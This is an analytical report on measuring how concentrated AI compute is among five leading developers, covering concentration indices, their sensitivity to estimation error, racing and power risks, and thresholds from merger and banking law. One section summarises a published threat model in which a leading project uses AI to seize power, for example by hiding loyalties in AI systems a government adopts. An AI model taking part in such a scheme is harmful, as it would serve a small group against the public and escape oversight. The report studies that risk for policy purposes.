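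The same method works for the combined categories in Epoch AI's data on chip owners. The "China" category accounts for just over 5% of the world's compute. It adds almost nothing to the HHI if thousands of companies share those chips, and only about 25 points if one company owns them all. Including smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9%, which could add at most about 81 points. The HHI among owners therefore depends little on how Chinese companies divide their chips.

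The category "Other" is harder to bound. The hyperscalers have 71% and China about 5%, so "Other" can be at most 24%. If a single owner held all of that, it would add 576 points (24 squared). Epoch AI describes the customers in this category as outside the largest cloud companies and the frontier developers, so it is reasonable to assume a limit on the size of each. If none has more than 5% of the world's compute, the category adds at most 120 points.

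### Changing the estimates

The next table shows how measurement error could affect the result. It uses Epoch AI's 90% intervals, which come from its models of power, spending and ownership. One developer at a time moves to the bottom or top of its interval while the other four stay at their medians.

| Developer moved | HHI at the bottom | HHI at the top |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,160 | 2,333 |
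| Google DeepMind | 2,219 | 2,449 |
| Anthropic | 2,283 | 2,227 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2,341 | 2,187 |
| SpaceXAI | 2,246 | 2,188 |

Adding a small amount of compute to one developer's fleet raises the HHI if that developer's percentage share is above the HHI divided by 100, which is 22.2 here, and otherwise lowers it. Of the five developers, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind are above that level. If Epoch AI has modestly underestimated Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute, the true HHI is therefore lower than 2,219.

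Google DeepMind's compute has the widest interval in absolute terms. At the top of the interval, 2.5 million H100e, it has the largest share, at 36%, and the HHI is about 2,450. At the bottom, 1 million H100e, it ranks third, behind OpenAI at 31% and Anthropic at 21%, and the HHI is 2,219, the same as at the medians. As Google DeepMind's compute decreases, the HHI first falls because the five shares become more equal, then rises because OpenAI's lead grows.

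The HHI can stay the same when the ranking changes because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who has them. Economists call this property anonymity, and Giles includes it among the standard requirements for a measure of inequality. Anonymity makes sense for comparing incomes, where it shouldn't matter who earns which income, but a regulator would certainly want to know if OpenAI and SpaceXAI exchanged their entire fleets, which would leave the HHI at 2,219. A report on concentration should therefore name the leader and give its share.

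Across all combinations of values within the five intervals, the HHI ranges from 2,061 to 2,808, which puts the effective number of developers between 3.6 and 4.9. The HHI is highest when Google DeepMind is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom of theirs. The finding that compute is divided as if among about four or five equal developers is therefore fairly secure, but OpenAI's lead is not.

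### Carrying the intervals through by simulation

It is very unlikely that all five estimates are at their extremes at once. A simulation gives a more realistic range:

1. Draw a random value for each input that affects several developers, such as the installation lag.
2. Draw the inputs that affect only one developer, and calculate the five fleets.
3. Turn the fleets into shares, calculate every index and record which developer is first.
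4. Repeat thousands of times. Report the median of each index, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and how often each developer came first.

Without Epoch AI's full models, we can approximate the result by treating the five errors as independent and giving each fleet a lognormal distribution that roughly matches its interval. The HHI then averages about 2,300, with a standard deviation of about 130. The average is higher than 2,219 because random errors tend to make the fleets' sizes more unequal. OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind in about 60% of cases.

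The estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI tend to be too high or too low together because all three depend on the installation lag. A longer lag means that a smaller share of Google's and Meta's chips was running. It also means that OpenAI's fleet contained fewer of Nvidia's newest chips, so the same electrical power supplied fewer H100e. If all three estimates were 15% too low, the true HHI would be about 2,274, and if they were about 15% too high, it would be about 2,170. An error that changed all five fleets by the same percentage would not change the HHI, because every share would stay the same.

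Other errors may run in opposite directions. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so if Google DeepMind uses a larger share of a given number of Google chips, fewer could be left for Anthropic. Drawing from each published interval separately misses both kinds of correlation. In Epoch AI's model of Google DeepMind, the laboratory's shares of Google's cloud and internal compute already tend to rise and fall together. Extending this approach across developers would mean drawing the installation lag once per round and using it in all three models.

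Correlation between estimates also affects which rankings are plausible. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is unlikely to be wrong, because part of each interval reflects uncertainty about the same total. Analysts can avoid mistaking overlap for an uncertain ranking by simulating the companies' compute jointly and counting how often one has more than the other.

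The HHI rose by 24 points between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, far less than the standard deviation of 130 for 2025 alone. But some errors persist from year to year, and much of their effect may cancel when one year is subtracted from the other. This could happen if Epoch AI gives Google DeepMind too large a share of Google's chips in both years. A simulation should therefore draw values for both years together and report a range for the difference.

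### A standard for reporting concentration

A single index can mislead in too many ways to be published alone. The table applies a fuller standard to the five developers.

| Item | Entry for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Population | The five US developers with the most compute, counted as laboratories, by compute used |
| Total | 6.1 million H100e, with no unnamed remainder |
| Largest share | OpenAI, 28% (22% to 33% across its own interval); Google DeepMind may have been ahead |
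| HHI | 2,219 (2,061 to 2,808 across all five intervals); minimum for five holders 2,000 |
| Effective number | 4.5 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Gini | 0.19 for five holders, or 0.23 with the small-sample correction |
| Same developers, worldwide total | HHI of 325 to 560, if no other user is larger than SpaceXAI |
| Same developers a year earlier | HHI of 2,195; no clear change |
| Data | Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026 |

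Stating which population a figure covers prevents the most common misuse, which is to quote a figure for a few leaders as if it covered everyone. For example, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates an HHI for private AI investment in the three leading countries and does not call the result a global index.

The entry for data should also describe their quality. *Artificial Intelligence* labels every figure as measured, derived from measurements, modelled, or a proxy, such as cloud revenue used in place of installed compute. All five fleet sizes are modelled under this scheme, although SpaceXAI's is based mostly on chip counts the company has disclosed. The date matters because estimates change. For example, using the slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's documentation would lower the HHI to 2,211.

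A trend should be measured for the same holders using one version of the data, as Epoch AI does for the five hyperscalers. Its early figures showed the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rising from about 60% at the start of 2024 to about two thirds, while its later figures showed a rise from 63% to 71%. Taking the starting point from one version and the end point from the other would exaggerate or understate the increase.

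Epoch AI chose its five developers because they were ahead in 2025 and 2026. A fixed group chosen this way will tend to show a rising share of the world's compute over the preceding years, because it leaves out companies that were once ahead and fell behind. A second series should therefore use the five largest developers in each year. If both series rise, the increase is not just a result of choosing the leading developers in hindsight.

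## Judging what a concentration figure says about risk

An HHI of 2,219 describes how five developers divide their compute. Connecting that figure to a harm takes further evidence, which differs for each harm. Developers that face little competition could overcharge customers. One developer could gain political power that nobody else can check. Rivals could also cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other, a danger that higher concentration might reduce.

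### Market power

Economists link the HHI to prices through a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, published in 1838. Firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. A firm with output *qᵢ* and unit cost *cᵢ* expands until its margin on one more unit equals what it loses from the lower price on everything else it sells:

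$$P - c_i = -P'(Q)\,q_i$$

Here *P* is the price and *Q* is the total output. Dividing by the price turns the right-hand side into *sᵢ*/*ε*, where *sᵢ* is the firm's share of sales as a fraction and *ε* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Averaging the margins, with each firm weighted by its share, gives:

$$\text{average margin} = \frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000 \times \varepsilon}$$

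If *ε* were 2, an HHI of 2,219 would imply an average margin of about 11% of the price. But the formula applies to shares of sales, not shares of an input such as compute. A developer can use half of its chips for research that earns nothing yet, and one with better methods can serve more customers with fewer chips. Cournot's model also assumes that firms sell identical products, while developers' AI models differ.

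Economies of scale could concentrate sales too. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) find that AI has large economies of scale because training a model is expensive and the developer pays for it only once. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 per unit of work sold to run. A developer that sells 1 billion units has to charge $3 per unit to break even, while one that sells 4 billion can charge $1.50. If this advantage is strong enough, the market becomes a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

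Korinek and Vipra describe today's competition as fierce, but they worry about tipping, where a leader's advantages build on each other until rivals can't catch up, and about vertical integration, where a developer joins with its suppliers or with companies that sell to consumers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, predicts that developers will have growing incentives to combine with chip makers. An index of developers' compute would miss such a deal. If OpenAI bought a chip designer, its share of compute would not change, but it could decide which rivals got chips.

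Even an HHI based on sales would be hard to interpret. Chad Syverson argued in *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (2019) that concentration is a poor measure of market power because it results from competition and may also weaken it. If customers get better at comparing prices, they move to the cheapest or best suppliers. Those suppliers grow, concentration rises, and margins may fall. A regulator therefore needs to look at prices, margins and the entry of new firms alongside the index. Margins are also hard to interpret in this industry, because developers have to recover training costs from them.

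### How a lead in compute could become political power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The part of their argument that concerns AI developers runs roughly as follows:

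1. Only a few projects can build the most advanced AI. Rising costs may reduce their number, or a government may merge them.
2. One project automates AI research before the others and starts to improve much faster.
3. It makes its lead last by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.
4. It keeps its most powerful systems for internal use, and a few executives or officials control access to them.
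5. Those people use the systems to seize power, for example by hacking military robots or by hiding loyalties to themselves in AI that the government later adopts. Nobody outside has AI good enough to catch them.

Compute share matters most for making a lead last. More chips let a developer run more experiments and more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100e by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run 1 million to 10 billion AI workers at once. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI could run 14,000 to 140 million on the 1.7 million H100e it had at the end of 2025.

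A range that wide is useless for setting an absolute threshold. It matters less when comparing developers, because the uncertainty about the brain affects them all equally. If two developers have equally efficient models, the one with twice the compute can run twice as many copies.

The other steps depend much less on compute share. In 2025 Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A developer could then gain an enormous lead while everyone's share of compute stayed the same. A compute index also doesn't measure who controls the chips inside a company, so it would be the same whether a board supervised their use or the chief executive could direct them in secret.

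It is also uncertain whether the number of frontier projects will shrink. Davidson and colleagues report that the models with the highest training costs came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty after that. Cheaper methods and stolen models could also help others catch up. Davidson and colleagues consider these reasons to doubt a decline weaker than the reasons to expect one. They think a coup would be much more likely with only one frontier project, but that the danger would be serious even with several. Their argument does not identify a share of compute at which the danger begins.

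Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* helps show how little of this risk a compute index covers. Under their definition, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power must severely disempower a majority of people, and the situation must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Unequal access to hardware is only one of the three ways they list for an actor to acquire power. The others are unequal access to software and combining ordinary access to AI with some other advantage. For example, a government could use AI to make its security services more repressive, and it could do so with a tiny share of the world's compute.

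### The case for fewer developers

Having fewer developers could also make AI safer. A small team of inspectors can examine two companies more thoroughly than twenty, and two companies can agree on limits more easily. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal for such limits from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

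Without such an agreement, competition may push developers to take risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
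- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which helps a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but only a little if they range from 0 to 10.

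Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *δse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *δ*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain and the cost are equal:

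$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Safety is complete if this comes to 1 or more. Otherwise, each additional team makes all the teams less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas at maximum enmity (*e* = 1). Each cell gives the probability of disaster with two teams, then with five.

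| What teams know | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 4 | *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Their own capability | 67%, 83% | 8%, 33% | 1.3%, 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67%, 83% | 23%, 45% | 10%, 22% |

Having fewer teams in the race is usually safer, but more teams can be safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

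In the model, more knowledge of teams' capabilities also tends to increase the danger, which weakens the case for having developers publish their compute. At maximum enmity, teams are safer when each knows only its own capability than when all know everyone's. The model therefore offers some support for having developers report their compute confidentially to a regulator.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and only the winner's precautions matter. Merging two teams leaves the new team no more capable than the old ones were, whereas two real developers would combine their chips. Most importantly, any AI that works counts as a success in the model, even if its owner then uses it to stage a coup.

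### Why the two arguments conflict

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader bases its safety level, *s*, on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a large lead lets it be careful. But in the argument about coups, a large lead is what lets a developer escape outside checks, so the same gap that reduces the danger from carelessness increases the danger of a coup.

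The HHI doesn't measure how far the largest developer is ahead of the others. It is 2,500 if four developers each have 25% of the compute, and also if one has 40% and four others have 15% each. Someone worried about coups should prefer the four equal developers, while someone worried about racing might prefer the group with a clear leader.

The HHI can rise while the leader's margin shrinks. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had merged at the end of 2025, the HHI for the five developers would have risen from 2,219 to about 2,609. The merged company would have overtaken OpenAI, and the gap between first and second place would have shrunk from 2.6 percentage points to 1.0. If capability followed compute, this would be more dangerous under the racing model, even with one fewer developer.

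The two arguments therefore support different thresholds. A cap on the leader's share would guard against unchecked power but keep the race close. A rule that tolerated mergers would often make the race less close but weaken that guard. Davidson and colleagues allow some compromise, since they advise governments to avoid a single centralised project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks".

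Reducing enmity between developers could resolve part of this conflict. In the racing model, when teams don't know their capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Safety agreements between five developers could therefore reduce the risk from racing as mergers would, without giving one company control over more chips. A regulator worried about both racing and concentration should try such agreements first, and the case for tolerating concentration is weak unless they fail.

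### How well compute predicts capability

Both arguments are about capability, so a compute index is useful for either only if more compute leads to better AI. Evidence from 2026 weakens the case for that link. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. That helps explain how Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs under 10^26 FLOP.

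Some of the gains come from training after a model has learned to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A developer can therefore improve a model a lot without repeating the first stage of training, although the later stage, reinforcement learning, also uses compute.

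Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, better methods can offset an *r*-fold compute gap in ln *r* / ln 6 years. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, which is equivalent to about seven months of improvement in methods. Its lead over Anthropic was equivalent to less than three months. Ranking developers' capabilities by their shares of compute is therefore unreliable unless they all have similar methods.

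Developers may not get the same capability from the same amount of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

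Better algorithms only partly substitute for compute, because many of them help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model at a time, might save about 10% of the compute in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If two developers know about this design, the one with larger training runs benefits more.

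Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time, and that allowing for this brings AI's contribution below half. His analysis uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

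$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If OpenAI and SpaceXAI had equal research labour and used the same fraction of their chips for research, OpenAI's 2.8-fold compute advantage would make its progress about 1.6 times as fast. But as AI takes over research, the labour runs on chips too. If AI did all the work, and labour and research compute both grew in proportion to total compute, their exponents would add up to 1 and OpenAI would progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but a compute lead plausibly matters more as AI does more of the research. Compute share could therefore become a better guide to which company is pulling ahead just as the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe becomes more realistic.

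A developer's share of research compute would be a better indicator of risk than its share of all compute, which includes the chips used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's allocation. Other developers would have to publish theirs before anyone could calculate shares of research compute.

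A compute index is least useful for judging the risk of harms that a single model can cause, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A developer with 1% of the world's compute can train such a model if its methods are good enough. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because clusters too small to monitor may become dangerous sooner than expected. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

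### Shared owners and suppliers

The effective number of 4.5 is calculated by counting the five developers as separate competitors. But Google owns one of the five and has invested in another, Anthropic. Because Google profits if Anthropic succeeds, it has less reason to compete hard against it.

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop adjust the HHI for such links. They use Cournot's model, but each firm's managers now care about rivals' profits to the extent that their own shareholders do. The modified index (MHHI) is:

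$$\text{MHHI} = \sum_j \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\, s_j s_k, \qquad \lambda_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\beta_{ij}}$$

*βᵢₖ* is investor *i*'s share of the profits of firm *k*, and *γᵢⱼ* is the investor's degree of control over firm *j*. The weight *λⱼₖ* is the value that firm *j*'s managers put on a dollar of firm *k*'s profit, relative to a dollar of firm *j*'s own profit. It is 1 when *j* and *k* are the same firm. If the firms have no shared owners, it is 0 for every other pair, and the index equals the ordinary HHI.

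The table applies this to the five developers' compute shares, with an invented stake of 15% in Anthropic held by Google.

| Arrangement | Added to the HHI | Modified index |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 2,219 |
| 15% of profits, no control | 75 | 2,294 |
| Full merger with Google DeepMind | 1,004 | 3,223 |
| 15% of profits, complete control | 3,421 | 5,640 |

A passive stake makes little difference, but complete control with a small stake is far worse than a merger. If Google controlled Anthropic but received only 15% of its profits, it could gain by making Anthropic's products worse, because it would bear only 15% of Anthropic's losses and keep everything it earned from customers who switched to Google.

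The index therefore depends heavily on who controls each company, which can't be determined from percentage stakes alone. A common shortcut is to assume that each investor's control is proportional to its shares. Suppose a fund holds 5% of each of the five developers, and all the other shareholders are tiny and different for each company. Under this assumption the fund's interests outweigh everyone else's, every *λ* is close to 1, and the index is close to 10,000, the value for a monopoly, even though 95% of each company is in separate hands. The index is also based on Cournot's model, which is about sales, so its values for compute are at best a rough indication of how much shared ownership could matter.

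Shared suppliers create a different weakness, because one company's decision or breakdown can affect several developers at once. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Nvidia's share alone contributes 6,889 to the HHI for chip sales, and the other sellers can add at most 289. The total is about three times the HHI for the five developers' compute.

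They also state that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute. That looks too high if it refers to ownership. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, and Meta owned more than a tenth of the total, which leaves less than 60% for these three. Even at the lower figure, a few suppliers could restrict most of the compute that independent developers rent. A regulator should therefore publish the concentration of chip sales and cloud ownership alongside the concentration among developers.

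### Combining several measures into one

Compute captures only part of an organisation's power, so another option is to combine several indicators into one index. In 2025, researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index to track how unevenly power is distributed as AI spreads. They cite V-Dem, which scores how democratic countries are, as a precedent, and argue that such indices have changed policy debates before.

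A composite score can include political influence and other kinds of power that chip counts miss, but it is hard to decide how much each kind should count. Suppose developer A scores 90 out of 100 for compute and 10 for political influence, while developer B scores 50 for both. A simple average gives both developers 50. Giving compute a weight of 70% puts A ahead, by 66 to 50. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root puts B ahead, by 50 to 30. No measurement could show which method is correct, because the answer depends on whether great strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

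A composite score can also hide changes in risk. If a developer lost compute and gained political influence, its score might stay the same even though the danger it posed was quite different. Scores for influence probably have to rely on expert judgement, which a company could dispute more easily than a count of its chips. Publishing separate figures for compute, sales, ownership and political influence avoids the choice of weights, but readers then have to decide which developer is the most powerful.

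## Learning from concentration thresholds already used in law

The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds in AI law are fixed amounts of compute. In other fields, governments have set thresholds using market shares or concentration indices since the 1960s, and merger law has the longest record of doing so. Bank regulators, the European Commission and, briefly in 2025, US export-control officials have also set thresholds that could serve as models for compute.

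### Merger control

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue to block it. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the guidelines the two agencies issued in 2023, they presume that a merger will harm competition in either of two cases:

- The market's HHI would be above 1,800 after the merger, and the merger would raise it by more than 100.
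- The merged firm's share would be above 30%, and the merger would raise the HHI by more than 100.

Two firms of equal size cross the 100-point line if each has a little over 7% of the market.

Crossing either line creates a presumption that the merger would harm competition, but does not make it illegal. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that competition would survive, and they need stronger evidence the further they are over the line. *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (Nocke and Whinston, 2022) cites a finding that the US government wins almost every case in which it establishes the presumption. The agencies are more lenient before a case reaches court. Between 1996 and 2011, the FTC approved many mergers above the lines without conditions, even after an in-depth review.

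The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The merged bank would have had at least 30% of its local market. The judges said this was clearly too much, but declined to name the smallest share that would be too much. In 2026, state attorneys general challenged Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. According to the Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), they relied on the presumption even though they put the combined share of key markets at roughly 27% or more. They later settled, as Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot* reports.

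### How the merger thresholds have changed

The first US merger guidelines, from 1968, used the shares of the merging firms and the combined share of the market's four largest firms. If those four had more than 75% of the market, a firm with 4% could not buy another with 4%, and a firm with 15% could not buy one with 1%. The HHI replaced this system in 1982.

| Guidelines | "Highly concentrated" market | Rise in HHI that counted against a merger there |
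|---|---|---|
| 1982 and 1992 | above 1,800 | more than 100 |
| 2010 | above 2,500 | more than 200 |
| 2023 | above 1,800 | more than 100 |

The 1982 guidelines also had a rule for dominant firms, which the agencies dropped in 1992. It applied when the market leader had a share of at least 35% and was more than twice as large as its nearest rival, and it counted against the leader's purchase of any firm with a share of 1% or more. Of these tests, it comes closest to measuring how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, which the HHI does not measure.

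None of the numbers has a well-documented basis. Nocke and Whinston write that the agencies never clearly explained the 1968 or 1982 thresholds, and that the agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 to match what they were already doing. In 2023 the agencies returned to the earlier thresholds, citing "experience and evidence developed since" 2010, but the guidelines do not present that evidence.

Court decisions have yet to show that returning to the HHI threshold of 1,800 makes a difference. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, found that in every agency case where a judge had cited the new guidelines, the merger would also have exceeded the 2010 thresholds. In the FTC's challenge to the fashion company Tapestry, for example, the merger would have raised the HHI by 1,499 points to 3,646.

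After a change of government, Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, told the FTC's staff to keep using the 2023 guidelines. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) confirms that they were still in use in July 2026, although the agencies have said they may revise them. The agencies now settle more cases, usually by requiring the companies to sell part of the business.

### Why the change in the HHI is a better test than its level

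Nocke and Whinston argue that regulators should look at how much a merger raises the HHI and mostly ignore how high the HHI is. They ask how far the merging firms' costs would have to fall for customers to be no worse off. If a small fall would be enough, the merger is probably harmless.

In Cournot's model, where each firm's margin is proportional to its output, the answer takes only a few steps. Customers are no worse off if the price stays the same. At that price the rivals have no reason to change their output, so the merged firm has to produce as much as its two parts did before. It will choose to do so only if its margin equals their two margins added together:

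$$P - \bar{c} = (P - c_1) + (P - c_2)$$

Here *P* is the price, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two firms' unit costs, and *c̄* is the merged firm's cost. Suppose the two firms have the same cost *c* and the same share *s*, written as a fraction. Each had a margin of *sP*/*ε*, where *ε* again measures how strongly demand responds to price. The required saving is then:

$$\frac{c - \bar{c}}{c} = \frac{s}{\varepsilon - s} = \frac{\sqrt{\Delta H/2}}{\varepsilon - \sqrt{\Delta H/2}}$$

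Δ*H* is the rise in the HHI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula does not include the other firms' shares.

In an invented example, two firms with 10% of the market each merge, and *ε* is 1.5. If eight other firms have 10% each, the HHI after the merger is 1,200. If two other firms have 40% each, it is 3,600. In both cases, the merger raises the HHI by 200 and the firms need to cut their costs by 7.1%, but under the 2023 guidelines the agencies would presume harm only in the second.

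The change in the HHI is an imperfect guide to the required saving when the merging firms differ in size. If they had shares of 18% and 2%, the required saving would be 2.7%, but it would still depend only on their own shares and on *ε*. Nocke and Whinston find the same in two models where firms sell different products and compete on price.

Nocke and Whinston then tested the idea on American beer, using earlier researchers' estimates of how drinkers in 39 local markets chose between the main brands of five brewers. They simulated all ten possible mergers between the brewers in each market, 390 in total, and calculated the saving each merger would need. In one version of the demand estimates, required savings were 3.15 percentage points higher for every extra 100 points of change in the HHI, but only 0.35 percentage points higher for every extra 1,000 points in its level, a result statistically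 indistinguishable from zero.

If mergers typically cut costs by 3%, the best rule for these markets would block any that raised the HHI by more than a threshold between 113 and 181. This simple rule did almost as well for consumers as judging every merger correctly, and much better than the 1982 or 2010 thresholds. The 2010 guidelines did worst where concentration was low. They treated mergers as safe if the HHI stayed below 1,500, but about two thirds of the simulated mergers in that group harmed consumers.

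The result depends on how much mergers cut costs. With savings of 5% or more, the 2010 thresholds look much more reasonable. Nocke and Whinston think 5% is optimistic for a typical merger, but there is little evidence. Studies of hospitals found no savings from local mergers, while concrete plants became about 6% more productive after rivals bought them.

The models' larger limitation is that they cover only the harm from a merged firm raising prices by itself. The level of the HHI could matter more if the danger is that all the remaining firms will stop competing. The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* focus mainly on this danger and discuss at length what makes collusion easy. Nocke and Whinston accept that the level could matter more in this case, but know of no general result connecting it to that harm. The 2023 guidelines moved partway towards their position by lowering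 the permitted rise in the HHI to 100 points while keeping a test based on its level.

### Caps on bank acquisitions

US banking law has two 10% caps on mergers and acquisitions. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 bars a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of all US deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars a financial company from merging with or buying another if the result would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all US financial companies. Liabilities include banks' other borrowing as well as deposits. The Federal Reserve calculates the total for all companies every year. Neither law includes a reason for choosing 10%.

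These caps are firmer than the merger presumption, because a company cannot escape them by showing that competition would survive. But they restrict only acquisitions. A bank can pass 10% by attracting more customers, and the only penalty is that it can no longer buy most other banks.

JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of US deposits when it bought First Republic in 2023. The purchase was lawful because the caps have exceptions for failing banks. Regulators preferred a larger JPMorgan to a disorderly collapse, so the caps did not prevent the purchase in the kind of emergency in which a big company is most likely to absorb a rival.

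The definitions in these caps have mattered as much as the numbers. Bank of America stayed just below the deposit cap when it bought FleetBoston in 2004. When it agreed to buy Merrill Lynch four years later, the cap did not apply because Merrill's deposit-taking subsidiaries did not legally count as banks. Dodd-Frank closed that gap. The liabilities cap also uses an odd definition, since regulators calculate a US company's "liabilities" as its risk-weighted assets minus its capital.

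### Scoring the world's most important banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, takes a more gradual approach. It scores large banks on size, activity across borders, links to other financial companies, complexity, and how hard their services would be to replace. For most indicators, a bank's score is its share of a total:

$$\text{indicator score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{the bank's amount}}{\text{total for all banks in the sample}}$$

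The overall score is the average of the five categories. The sample contains about 75 of the world's largest banks, so the total covers most international banking but leaves out thousands of small banks. A bank that scores 130 or more, equivalent to an average share of 1.3%, must fund itself with extra capital from shareholders:

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
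| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. The committee chose the original cut-off by looking at where banks' scores clustered, and let national supervisors use their judgement to add banks. It intended the top band to stay empty, as a deterrent. In the November 2025 list of 29 banks, JPMorgan Chase was alone in the 2.5% band.

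The score applies however a bank grew, so it covers the internal growth that the US caps leave out, and it makes growth more expensive without forbidding it. But banks know when regulators will measure them, and researchers have found that some shrink the relevant activities at the end of the year and expand them again afterwards. In March 2024, the committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead.

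A bank's score based on shares also depends on the size of other banks. If every bank grows by 20%, no score changes, although a failure could now do more damage. If a bank's rivals shrink, its score rises even though the bank itself hasn't changed. The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule deals with this problem by also scoring US banks against fixed amounts instead of changing world totals, and applying whichever charge is higher. The drawback of the second score is that it drifts upwards as the economy grows.

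The committee can calculate totals only because banks report well before they reach the threshold for extra capital requirements. Banks with more than €200 billion of assets and other exposures must publish the figures used to calculate their scores, and many of them never have to hold the extra capital.

### The EU's Digital Markets Act

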